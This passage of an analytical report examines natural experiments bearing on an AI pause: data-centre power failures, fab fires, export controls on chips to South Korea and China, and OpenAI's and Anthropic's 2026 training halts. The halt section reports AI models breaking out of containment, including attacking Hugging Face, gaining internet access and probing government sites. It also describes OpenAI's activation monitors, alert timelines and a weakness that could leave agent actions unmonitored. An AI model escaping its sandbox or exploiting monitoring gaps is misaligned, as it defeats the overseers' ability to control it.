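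SpaceXAI has had longer-lasting trouble with power. According to Owen (2026), *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35*, a blog's summary of a CNBC film, the company planned to run its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, on gas turbines without the public grid. The data centre's demand for power damaged the turbines, and the company went back to the grid, with gas and batteries in reserve.

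Power problems are therefore a plausible cause of the delay to Grok 5, the company's next major model, but not the only one. The model was due in the first quarter of 2026 and was still unreleased in early December, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Musk said his engineers had spent six to eight months rewriting the software for training and running models. He had said in April that the newer Colossus II was training seven models at once, which does not suggest a long blackout. Nobody outside the company can say how many weeks the power failures delayed the model, if at all.

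Delays in energy supply can also hold up data centres that are not yet running. In September 2026 Oracle sent the developer of a New Mexico data centre a notice of force majeure, a contract term for events beyond a party's control, over such delays (Wheatley, 2026, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*). This kind of delay slows growth without interrupting existing work.

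The clearest displacement in these cases involved SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. SpaceX had trouble with mismatched chips and slow connections between Colossus 1 and its other sites, so it rented the data centre to Anthropic, a direct rival, for $1.25 billion a month, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). A company that paused its own training would be tempted to do the same. Unless the pause also covered the use of its idle chips, the company could end up funding its pause by speeding up a competitor.

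### One producer or the whole field

Naka recovered in 97 days partly because the rest of the industry was still operating. Machine makers had equipment to sell, builders had people to send, and other fabs took over some of the orders. If fifty fabs had burned that week, they would have competed for the same replacement machines and the same 1,600 helpers. Something similar happened on a small scale in Texas, where Samsung, NXP and Infineon all lost production at once in a market with little spare supply.

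When one producer halts, the rest of the field keeps working, so on restarting it can also buy newer machines and hire people who have kept in practice elsewhere. Replacements with higher capacity let Renesas reach full output without four of the machines it had lost. After a halt to the whole field, nobody would have kept in practice, and any loss of know-how of the kind Benkard estimated would affect every company at once.

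A chip factory damaged by fire makes fewer chips, and it can't make up most of the lost output after it reopens because it can only run at its capacity. If AI companies paused training while the factories kept working, they would instead build up an overhang of chips.

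## Export cut-offs: chip materials for South Korea and AI chips for China

Storms and fires stopped chip factories by accident, but a government can also deliberately hold up work in another country by stopping its own companies from selling what that work needs. Japan restricted three materials for South Korean chipmakers in 2019, and the United States has restricted AI chips for China since October 2022. Both cut-offs affected one competitor while others carried on, as a pause in a single country would. But the targets hadn't agreed to the restrictions, so they had good reason to look for ways around them.

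### Three materials for South Korean factories

On 1 July 2019 Japan announced stricter licensing, from 4 July, for exports of hydrogen fluoride, photoresists and fluorinated polyimides to South Korea, according to EY (2019). Chipmakers use photoresists to print circuits and hydrogen fluoride to etch them, and screen makers use the polyimides in flexible displays. Japan cited national security, but South Korea saw the move as retaliation for court rulings on forced labour under Japanese colonial rule.

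Dumas (2021) writes in *Japan-South Korea's Rivalry* that the announcement threw the electronics industry into disarray. But Makioka and Zhang (2024) found that the controls caused a large fall in exports of only one of the three materials, hydrogen fluoride. Japan shipped 479 tonnes of it to South Korea in July, 83.7% less than in June (The Japan Times, 2019). Japan had been supplying 44% of South Korea's imports of the chemical, so the drop removed roughly 37% of the usual foreign supply (0.44 × 0.837).

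South Korean buyers turned to suppliers in Belgium, the United States and Taiwan, and domestic producers expanded. According to the Korean trade paper ETNews, SoulBrain doubled its planned output of high-purity liquid hydrogen fluoride and SK Materials learned to make the gas. Trade records do not show how much chipmakers relied on stockpiles in the first weeks. Production cannot have suffered much for long, because ETNews attributes a rise in 2020 imports of the other two materials to a boom in the country's chip industry.

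The import shares in the table come from *What materials Tokyo put on export restriction list to S. Korea?* (2019), by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, and the changes are those Asia Business Daily reported in June 2020.

| Material | Japan's share of South Korean imports, January–May 2019 | Dependence on Japan a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 44% | Down 33 percentage points |
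| Photoresists | 92% | Down 6 percentage points |
| Fluorinated polyimides | 94% | Still above 90% |

Of the three materials, South Korea mostly replaced hydrogen fluoride, which it could already buy elsewhere. Japan had far more power over the other two, but it kept licensing their export. In December 2019 it let exporters of photoresists apply for a bulk licence covering three years' supply (Shilov 2019, *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea*). Japan lifted the remaining controls in March 2023, when relations improved. Judging by the 2020 figures, the dispute left South Korea with a bigger hydrogen fluoride industry and Japanese exporters with a much smaller share of that market.

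Advanced AI chips are more like photoresists than hydrogen fluoride, because few companies can make them and newcomers need years to catch up. But the United States has actually withheld these chips from China.

### What the United States has restricted

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, issued its first broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. The goal was to slow China's progress in AI, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The government has since tightened the rules overall, though it has loosened them at times.

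| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS restricts advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them |
| October–November 2023 | BIS tightens the chip limits and requires licences for sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries |
| December 2024 | BIS restricts more chipmaking tools |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule |
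| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it will not enforce that rule |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS agrees to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case |
| 31 May 2026 | BIS says Chinese-owned companies abroad still need licences |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access to chips in data centres abroad |

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the latest rule. A company now needs a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which BIS calculates from a chip's speed. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Linked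 data centres count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by spreading a large customer over many small linked sites.

Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat works only on operators who want more American chips. BIS also thinks chips are leaking to China through Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, so the rule adds a licence requirement for exports to those countries unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

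### Old stocks, permitted chips and smuggled ones

Chinese companies began by stockpiling, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper that opposes loosening AI rules to win a race. Stockpiles delay the effect of a cut-off, much as old data let biologists keep publishing after their laboratories closed in 2020.

Nvidia also redesigned its products to fit the rules. After October 2022 it sold China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The October 2023 rules covered the H800 too, so Nvidia offered the H20, which calculates much more slowly. The Chinese company Tencent used H20s to power its Hunyuan-Large model. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argues that such gains in efficiency had already eroded the advantage the controls were meant to protect.

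In April 2025 the US government restricted the H20 as well, but it relented that summer. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then dropped the presumption against selling China the H200, a better chip than any Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. So Chinese developers may have obtained some of the hardware they now use because the US government loosened its rules, not because anyone evaded them.

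Smuggling is harder to measure. In a July 2026 social media post, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms, and of using others in Thailand. He thought Moonshot had probably trained its models on them. Kratsios works for the government that enforces the controls. Neither Nvidia nor Moonshot responded to requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

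*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a much larger estimate, based on data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is 750,000 to a million chips if each draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Chinese companies would have spread them over many projects, including serving customers, but even a fraction could train a competitive model.

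Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had reached $2.8 million by November 2026. The rising price suggests that smugglers could not meet demand. Export controls can therefore make computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers even when many chips are smuggled in.

### Renting chips in other countries

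A Chinese developer can train a model without owning chips by sending its data to a foreign data centre and downloading the trained model. Until November 2026, American law did not stop cloud companies from selling computing power to Chinese customers, and Moonshot was reportedly seeking access to Nvidia chips in Europe that month (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

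Chinese companies could also buy chips for their own foreign subsidiaries, though the law on this was unclear for a year. BIS had required licences for such sales since November 2023, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig says that the requirement never lapsed. But after BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, many people thought the sales no longer needed a licence. Nobody knows how many chips companies exported this way before BIS issued guidance in May 2026, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using those chips.

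Nvidia acted against rentals before the government did. Downing reported on 9 November that Nvidia's partners faced a quota of 51% for customers from outside China. BIS announced its own rule six days later, which was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

Formally closing the rental route took over four years, from October 2022 to November 2026. A limit on AI training inside one country would face the same problem from the start, because the customer, the data centre and the chip's owner can all be in different countries.

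### Huawei's chips

Huawei, the telecommunications company, is China's main hope for replacing Nvidia. There is little public evidence about how well its chips handle the largest training runs, but the behaviour of Chinese developers suggests that the chips are worse than Nvidia's, scarcer, or both. Otherwise Moonshot would have little reason to look for Nvidia chips to rent in Europe, and buyers would have little reason to pay $2.8 million for a smuggled rack of them.

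*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists "maturing chip stacks" among the Chinese laboratories' troubles, meaning that domestic chips and software are not ready yet. The US controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to keep them that way. South Korean firms could expand their hydrogen fluoride plants within about a year, whereas China has to copy the chips, the factories and many of the machines inside them.

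### Training with less compute

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, became famous for needing little hardware. According to its December 2024 report on the V3 model, the final training run used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly eight weeks. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls the H800s compliant with export rules, while *Mutually Assured Deregulation* calls them restricted. Both descriptions are fair, because Nvidia could sell the chips to China until late 2023 but not afterwards. Had DeepSeek rented the same number of H800s abroad under the new remote-access rule, it would have exceeded its threshold almost threefold.

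Most of DeepSeek's saving in training compute seems to reflect a trend that helped developers everywhere, though many people concluded that the export controls had forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, estimates that V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, about a sixth of the 2.1 × 10²⁵ used for GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, the estimate Carlsmith uses, then it falls by a factor of about six in 21 months (2^(21/8) ≈ 6.2). DeepSeek did somewhat better than that, because V3 was also the stronger model.

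The difference in compute grew after V3. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, used 4.2 × 10²⁴ calculations, and that the American model Grok 4, released four months earlier, used 5 × 10²⁶. Kimi scored only slightly lower on Epoch AI's index of capabilities (145 against 147) with less than a hundredth of the compute. The Grok figure is speculative, but even if it is several times too high, the difference is still large.

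Chinese developers may also learn from American models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. This takes far less compute than finding the answers independently. Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, and had switched between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts told her that this was not the only explanation for the companies' progress.

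Distillation matters for any American slowdown because a developer that depends on copying cannot get far ahead of what it copies. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask instead how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate what China would achieve with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and similar means. If much of China's progress depends on smuggling, distillation and the like, it would slow when American progress did, and better security could slow it further.

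### What the controls did to companies

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no evidence that export controls had hindered innovation. The affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. This is evidence that Chinese chip companies did not give up, but patents measure effort better than results, because a company that has to reinvent a machine it used to buy will file many patents. Beijing also gave its chip industry more support over the same period, so the extra spending cannot all be attributed to the controls.

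American suppliers lost customers. Nvidia faced a loss of $8 billion in sales in a single quarter, according to the same paper. In the broadest study, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2024, Matteo Crosignani and colleagues found that after the government restricted sales to some Chinese customers, American suppliers also dropped unrestricted ones. The affected suppliers lost $130 billion in stock market value, and their profits, employment and bank lending fell. The researchers found no sign that the suppliers had replaced the lost business by moving supply chains home or to friendly countries.

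Nvidia, by contrast, could sell many of the withheld chips to American AI companies, which have been buying all they can get. Those sales would reduce its loss and help China's competitors. They would also make the controls look more effective at slowing China than they were, since some of the gap between the two countries would come from faster American progress.

### How far behind Chinese models are

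Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The newest models in that comparison date from December 2025.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, measures the gap in more detail. It estimates the models' ability and the tasks' difficulty together, as if the models were students and the tasks were exam questions. CAISI (2026) used this method to test DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine sets of tasks in cybersecurity, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

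On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 looked only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing any results, and some of them were not public, so V4's developers could not have tuned the model to those. On one private test, which involves rewriting software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI works for a government with an interest in the result, but its method is better than DeepSeek's.

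Two months later the gap looked smaller. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. On cybersecurity tasks it matched an Anthropic model from February. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyberattacks. In a simulated 32-step break-in, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved attacking the software inside a web browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target. The best American models did so about 20 times on average.

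EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported on 4 December that Moonshot's next model had matched an American one within 93 days. On a separate index, Moonshot's model was 11 to 12 points behind the best American systems.

| Source | Chinese models | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Leading models, 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
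| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
| EconoTimes | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | About 3 months behind one American model |

Other reports measure the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that it averaged 10–15% over the year to mid-2026, and was 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state newspaper China Daily gave a figure of about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's 2026 AI Index also found that the gap had largely closed.

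Percentage gaps between models shrink when tests become too easy. If the best American model solves 97% of the tasks and the best Chinese model solves 94%, the gap is about 3%, although the Chinese model fails twice as often. CAISI's results show the same problem, with V4 and GPT-5.5 within three points of each other on two of its mathematics tests but 34 points apart on the software test. Estimates in months are also imperfect because they depend on which models the testers pick, but a gap measured in months does not disappear just because all the models score well.

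These figures don't show how far behind China would be without the controls, because there is no China with unrestricted access to chips to compare it with. Mistral, a French company that faces no such limits, is a crude comparison. Its Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored about 135 on Epoch AI's index, below the 139 of DeepSeek's R1, released that January. Access to chips is clearly not enough to keep a developer near the frontier, and money, talent and ambition might explain as much of China's position as the controls do.

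The strictest rule is also too new to show up in any of these measurements. Ahmed reported in November 2026 that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

A shortage of chips could widen the gap between Chinese and American models by making Chinese releases less frequent. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model every six months, and each matches the best American model of six months before. Its lag would grow from 6 months on release day to 12 just before the next release, an average of 9. With a year between releases, the lag would grow from 6 months to 18, an average of 12. The slower schedule would add three months to the average lag even if each new model were still only six months behind on release. The effect on China as a whole would be smaller if other Chinese companies released models in between, but the shortage could slow their releases too.

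In the same evaluations, GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, and neither its safeguards nor Kimi K3's stopped the models from helping to develop cyberattacks. Anyone can download both models and remove the safeguards they have. No one has shown that the chip controls made Chinese safeguards weaker. Still, anyone who restricts the more careful developers hoping to make AI safer should check who takes over the work.

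### Bought time or a faster rival

One reading of this record is that the controls delayed Chinese companies. These companies smuggle chips, rent them and economise on them because they cannot buy what their competitors buy, and each workaround takes money or effort. On this reading, the controls worked whenever the government enforced them, and Chinese companies would be further behind if it had closed the loopholes sooner.

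The export controls also hastened the growth of a rival supply chain. Before 2022, Chinese AI developers had little reason to buy untested domestic chips when Nvidia's were better. The controls gave Huawei customers who had no other supplier, and their orders and complaints help it improve. South Korea's hydrogen fluoride makers expanded for the same reason. If China eventually makes its own advanced chips, the United States will lose both the sales and the ability to cut off China's supply.

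Both readings can be true, since an export control can slow Chinese AI for five years and still strengthen Chinese chipmakers over ten. Whether the control was worthwhile then depends on how valuable the extra time was and how people used it. Supporters of a pause face the same trade-off, and people can cite a rival that is months behind as an argument for or against slowing down.

If Chinese developers' lag grows after February 2027, when existing data centres will need licences, then a shortage of chips was holding them back. The lag has to be measured with tests that developers have not seen, and it might not change until late 2027, because companies can still release models they trained before the deadline. If the lag stays the same, either chips mattered less than people thought or companies are getting around the new rule as they did the old ones.

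The hardware used for the largest Chinese training runs would be better evidence than sales figures alone, because a developer can train a model on Nvidia's chips and run the finished model on Huawei's. Growth in Huawei's output would not prove that the controls caused it, since China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022. It would be better to compare AI chips with Chinese products that had similar subsidies but faced no American restrictions.

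It would also help to see what Chinese companies buy when they have a choice. In the year after Japan's controls began, South Korea kept buying Japanese photoresists but did not return to its old dependence on Japanese hydrogen fluoride. The U.S. decision to consider H200 sales case by case is a partial test. If Chinese developers buy as many as Washington will license, domestic chips are not yet good enough to replace the H200. If they turn it down, either China has a working rival supply chain or Beijing is forcing them to use domestic chips.

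Much of this information is becoming harder to get. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers only 10–20% of China's total AI computing power, and suggests that American restrictions may have made Chinese owners more secretive, especially any who use smuggled chips. Inspectors enforcing an international limit on AI training would need to find the machines that owners keep secret.

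## The AI developers' own halts in 2026

While the US government was trying to slow Chinese AI developers, two leading American developers voluntarily stopped some of their work. OpenAI did so several times between July and October 2026, and in November Anthropic postponed its next large training run. These halts are weaker natural experiments than a fire or an export ban, because the companies chose what to stop and when, and most of the evidence comes from them. But they come closer than any earlier case to what a pause on AI would involve.

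### A promise to pause, withdrawn

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy committed it to pause automatically if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. On 24 February it weakened this commitment to pausing only if it judged both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk was "material". It kept its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons and its board's oversight of safety.

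The company's reason was that it did not want to delay a risky model while its rivals went ahead with theirs. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* quotes a reply from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, who said that AI companies had created the race themselves by stalling regulation for years. He thinks the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

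Tegmark may well be right about the past, but his argument is no guide for a company already in the race. The episode shows that outsiders cannot rely on a company's promise to pause, because the company can rewrite the promise when keeping it starts to hurt the company. Voluntary rules can still help, because a government can more easily require a practice that several companies already follow.

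### What stopped and what carried on

Most of the halts affected reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts, but Anthropic's delay affects pretraining, the first large stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data.

| Start of halt | Trigger | What stopped | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July, OpenAI | Its models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and some other work with frontier models | Two weeks for the reinforcement learning | Other research, under tighter controls |
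| By mid-August, OpenAI | The July incident and early test results for a new model, Astra | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | Smaller training runs and tests |
| 7 August, OpenAI | Tests could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra | Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | Until each job met the rules | Work on other models |
| 20 September, OpenAI | A research model gained limited internet access | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Tests of the company's defences |
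| November, Anthropic | No incident, according to the company | Pretraining of its next generation of models | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | Research and existing models |

In the July and September incidents, models got past the safeguards meant to contain them. The July pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped any of its development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

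The August restriction is the clearest case of a rule written in advance causing a halt. OpenAI first published its risk scale, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. A model reaches the critical level for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company could not rule this out for Astra. The framework then required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra, since training and tests that met the new rules could go ahead.

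The improvements OpenAI made during the summer did not prevent the September incident, though the company says it contained that one. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that the pause that followed was OpenAI's second in three months. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI barred internet access, had teams of AI agents attack its defences and fixed the flaws they found before it resumed training on 1 October. It announced the restart on 23 October. The Reuters report does not mention the large run OpenAI put on hold in August.

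Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that no incident caused the company's delay. He says the company decided to require better alignment and better protection of its model weights than it had at the time. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports rumours that Anthropic had found a new way to defeat encryption, but the company has not confirmed them and some experts think they are overblown. Although the headline refers to a release, January is the earliest date for starting pretraining, and the finished model will come later.

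*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) describes two smaller steps that Anthropic has also taken. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, which has delayed some launches. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research aimed at improving later ones. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may grow longer. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research enough to cross a threshold in the company's own safety rules.

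### Where the computing power went

The best evidence on displacement comes from OpenAI's records of how it used its GPUs, the chips that train its models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares the week after the Astra restriction with the period just before it. The number of GPUs doing reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number working on other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

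These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs devoted to reinforcement learning. If 1,000 GPUs were in use before the restriction, about 255 were on Astra-class models and 745 on others. Astra-class models lost 151 GPUs (255 × 0.592) and the others gained 128 (745 × 0.172), so the total fell to 977. The restriction therefore reduced reinforcement learning as a whole by about 2%, although it cut work on Astra-class models by more than half.

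If Astra was the danger, moving the chips to weaker models reduced that danger for as long as the restriction lasted. But it did very little to slow AI progress, because what researchers learn from weaker models can help them build stronger ones.

On 20 July OpenAI temporarily closed the service that its training jobs ran on, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their systems. Researchers probably had less to switch to in this shutdown, because it affected every model that used the service. But OpenAI's figures cover only reinforcement learning, so some of the chips may have gone to other kinds of work.

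One week at one company is weak evidence, and OpenAI chose what to publish. But it had little reason to invent a figure that makes its own restriction look ineffective. Anthropic faces the same temptation on a larger scale, because pretraining a frontier model occupies many chips for weeks, and a company that pays for them is unlikely to leave them idle until January.

### Did rivals use the time?

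OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks, and the company announced it only afterwards, on 18 August, so competitors had little chance to exploit it. Anthropic had disclosed three similar incidents involving its own models in July, and it paused some training around the same time.

By November there were clear signs of acceleration elsewhere. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR's researchers attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. The day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for gains in its Gemini models.

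None of this shows that anyone sped up because a competitor had stopped. The field was accelerating anyway, so a week's delay probably sets a company back further than it would have a year ago. But both companies have lost time, about 25 days over OpenAI's two training pauses and at least 42 from Anthropic's delay, so the gap between them may have changed less than if only one had been delayed.

The effect of Anthropic's delay on its rivals will probably not be visible until well into 2027, because the postponed run would not have produced a finished model for some time.

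### Safety work during the halts

Some safety work stopped at first. Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI paused every job on its research clusters in which a frontier model could run code or use tools with access to the internet. Many safety tests need models to have these abilities, because they check what a model does when it can act. The company then decided job by job what could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company gave priority to safety and alignment work when moving jobs to its more secure systems. India's lockdown rules gave no such priority to factories that were dangerous when idle.

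OpenAI has not said how many days of safety research it lost. But most of the computing power it used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models between 20 July and 6 August went to runs intended mainly to test the new safeguards. The halt therefore seems to have briefly interrupted safety work and then increased safety's share of the work on the most capable models.

The new monitoring is expensive. Automated detectors check a model's internal activity as it generates text and pass anything suspicious to more thorough systems. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The model could therefore keep working for about an hour after the detectors first flag a problem.

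OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use to run, so a job that needs 1,000 GPUs to run a model would need about 200 more to monitor it. Unlike the two weeks of lost training, this demand for computing power is ongoing, which gives a company a reason to cut back on monitoring when competition gets tougher. Before July, OpenAI had monitored the jobs it thought riskiest but not every job in which a model used tools.

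Outside checks have been limited. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal system in a pilot earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that could have left agents' actions unmonitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it uses, but the reviewers have not verified this.

### Staff and release dates

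In recent months Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Nolan reports that the first group will stay in their new jobs indefinitely. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI has also shifted resources towards safety.

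Keeping everyone on the payroll avoids the lasting loss of staff that followed lapsed NIH grants, and the same people can make the restart safer. The moves are also harder to fake than an announcement, since hundreds of colleagues would notice if the new jobs weren't real. But Anthropic has also lost safety staff. According to Nolan, several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months, and some argue that it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors.

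Anthropic reports that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but it suggests that the company had a lot of security work to do before January.

Release dates have moved less than training dates. In August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones (Liu, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, on the Chinese news site Yicai). The restrictions of 7 August delayed Astra's release by three months at most, since the public was using an updated version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November.

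### Six weeks or three days

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, thinks the delay will hardly matter. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the group's model puts the effect at two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

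Amodei is talking about Anthropic's position in the race, whereas Lifland is talking about when dangerous capabilities will arrive. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while the run waits, and the delayed run can then use those improvements. Delaying one stage of training by six weeks therefore delays progress by much less than six weeks.

Lifland's group expects more from the waiting period, because it applies to every new model rather than once.

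| Measure | Delay until AI does all AI research | Delay until AI does nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| A wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| A wait of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The estimates are medians of wide ranges, and they assume that the rule stays in force throughout and covers each small improvement to a model. The second assumption is generous, since a company could argue that a minor upgrade does not advance the frontier. The estimates are still useful for comparing the two policies. By these estimates, a two-week wait after every model has several times the effect of a single six-week delay.

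Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for models significantly more capable than earlier ones. He also proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, a government power to block dangerous models, and a legal requirement for the evaluators he called for in September. Lotz (2026) adds in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that most state laws could exceed.

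Lifland supports the assessments, the tests and the evaluators. But he thinks a limit on the computing power companies spend on AI research would work better than blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. OpenAI's Astra figures support this. Blocking one model leaves the chips free for work on others, which a limit on research computing would prevent.

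### Competition with China and the case for a full pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits will be great, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

How much a pause would help China depends on the size of the American lead. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which is close to the outside estimates of recent years. Six weeks is 12% of a 12-month lead and 23% of a six-month one. A year's halt would erase the lead if Chinese developers kept their old pace. They might not, because some of their progress seems to come from copying American models, and better security would make model weights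 harder to steal. Anthropic's delay is therefore partly meant to protect the American lead, though it also shortens it.

Lifland agrees that the lead is short but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks the world needs many years of slower development to make the risk very small, and that researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. No American slowdown could last that long without China's agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, he would have American companies resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

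If American companies have a one-year lead over Chinese companies and safety research needs nine more months, they could slow down on their own and finish the research in time. If the research needs five years, the lead would give them only one of those years, and only an agreement could provide the other four. Most of the disagreement about China is about how long the research will take, which nobody can measure in advance.

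The nuclear test moratorium offers some support for Lifland's first step, since a unilateral Soviet halt helped bring it about. But the Soviet Union broke that halt before the joint moratorium began, and a treaty took another five years. The White House has made a much smaller start with China through a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes.

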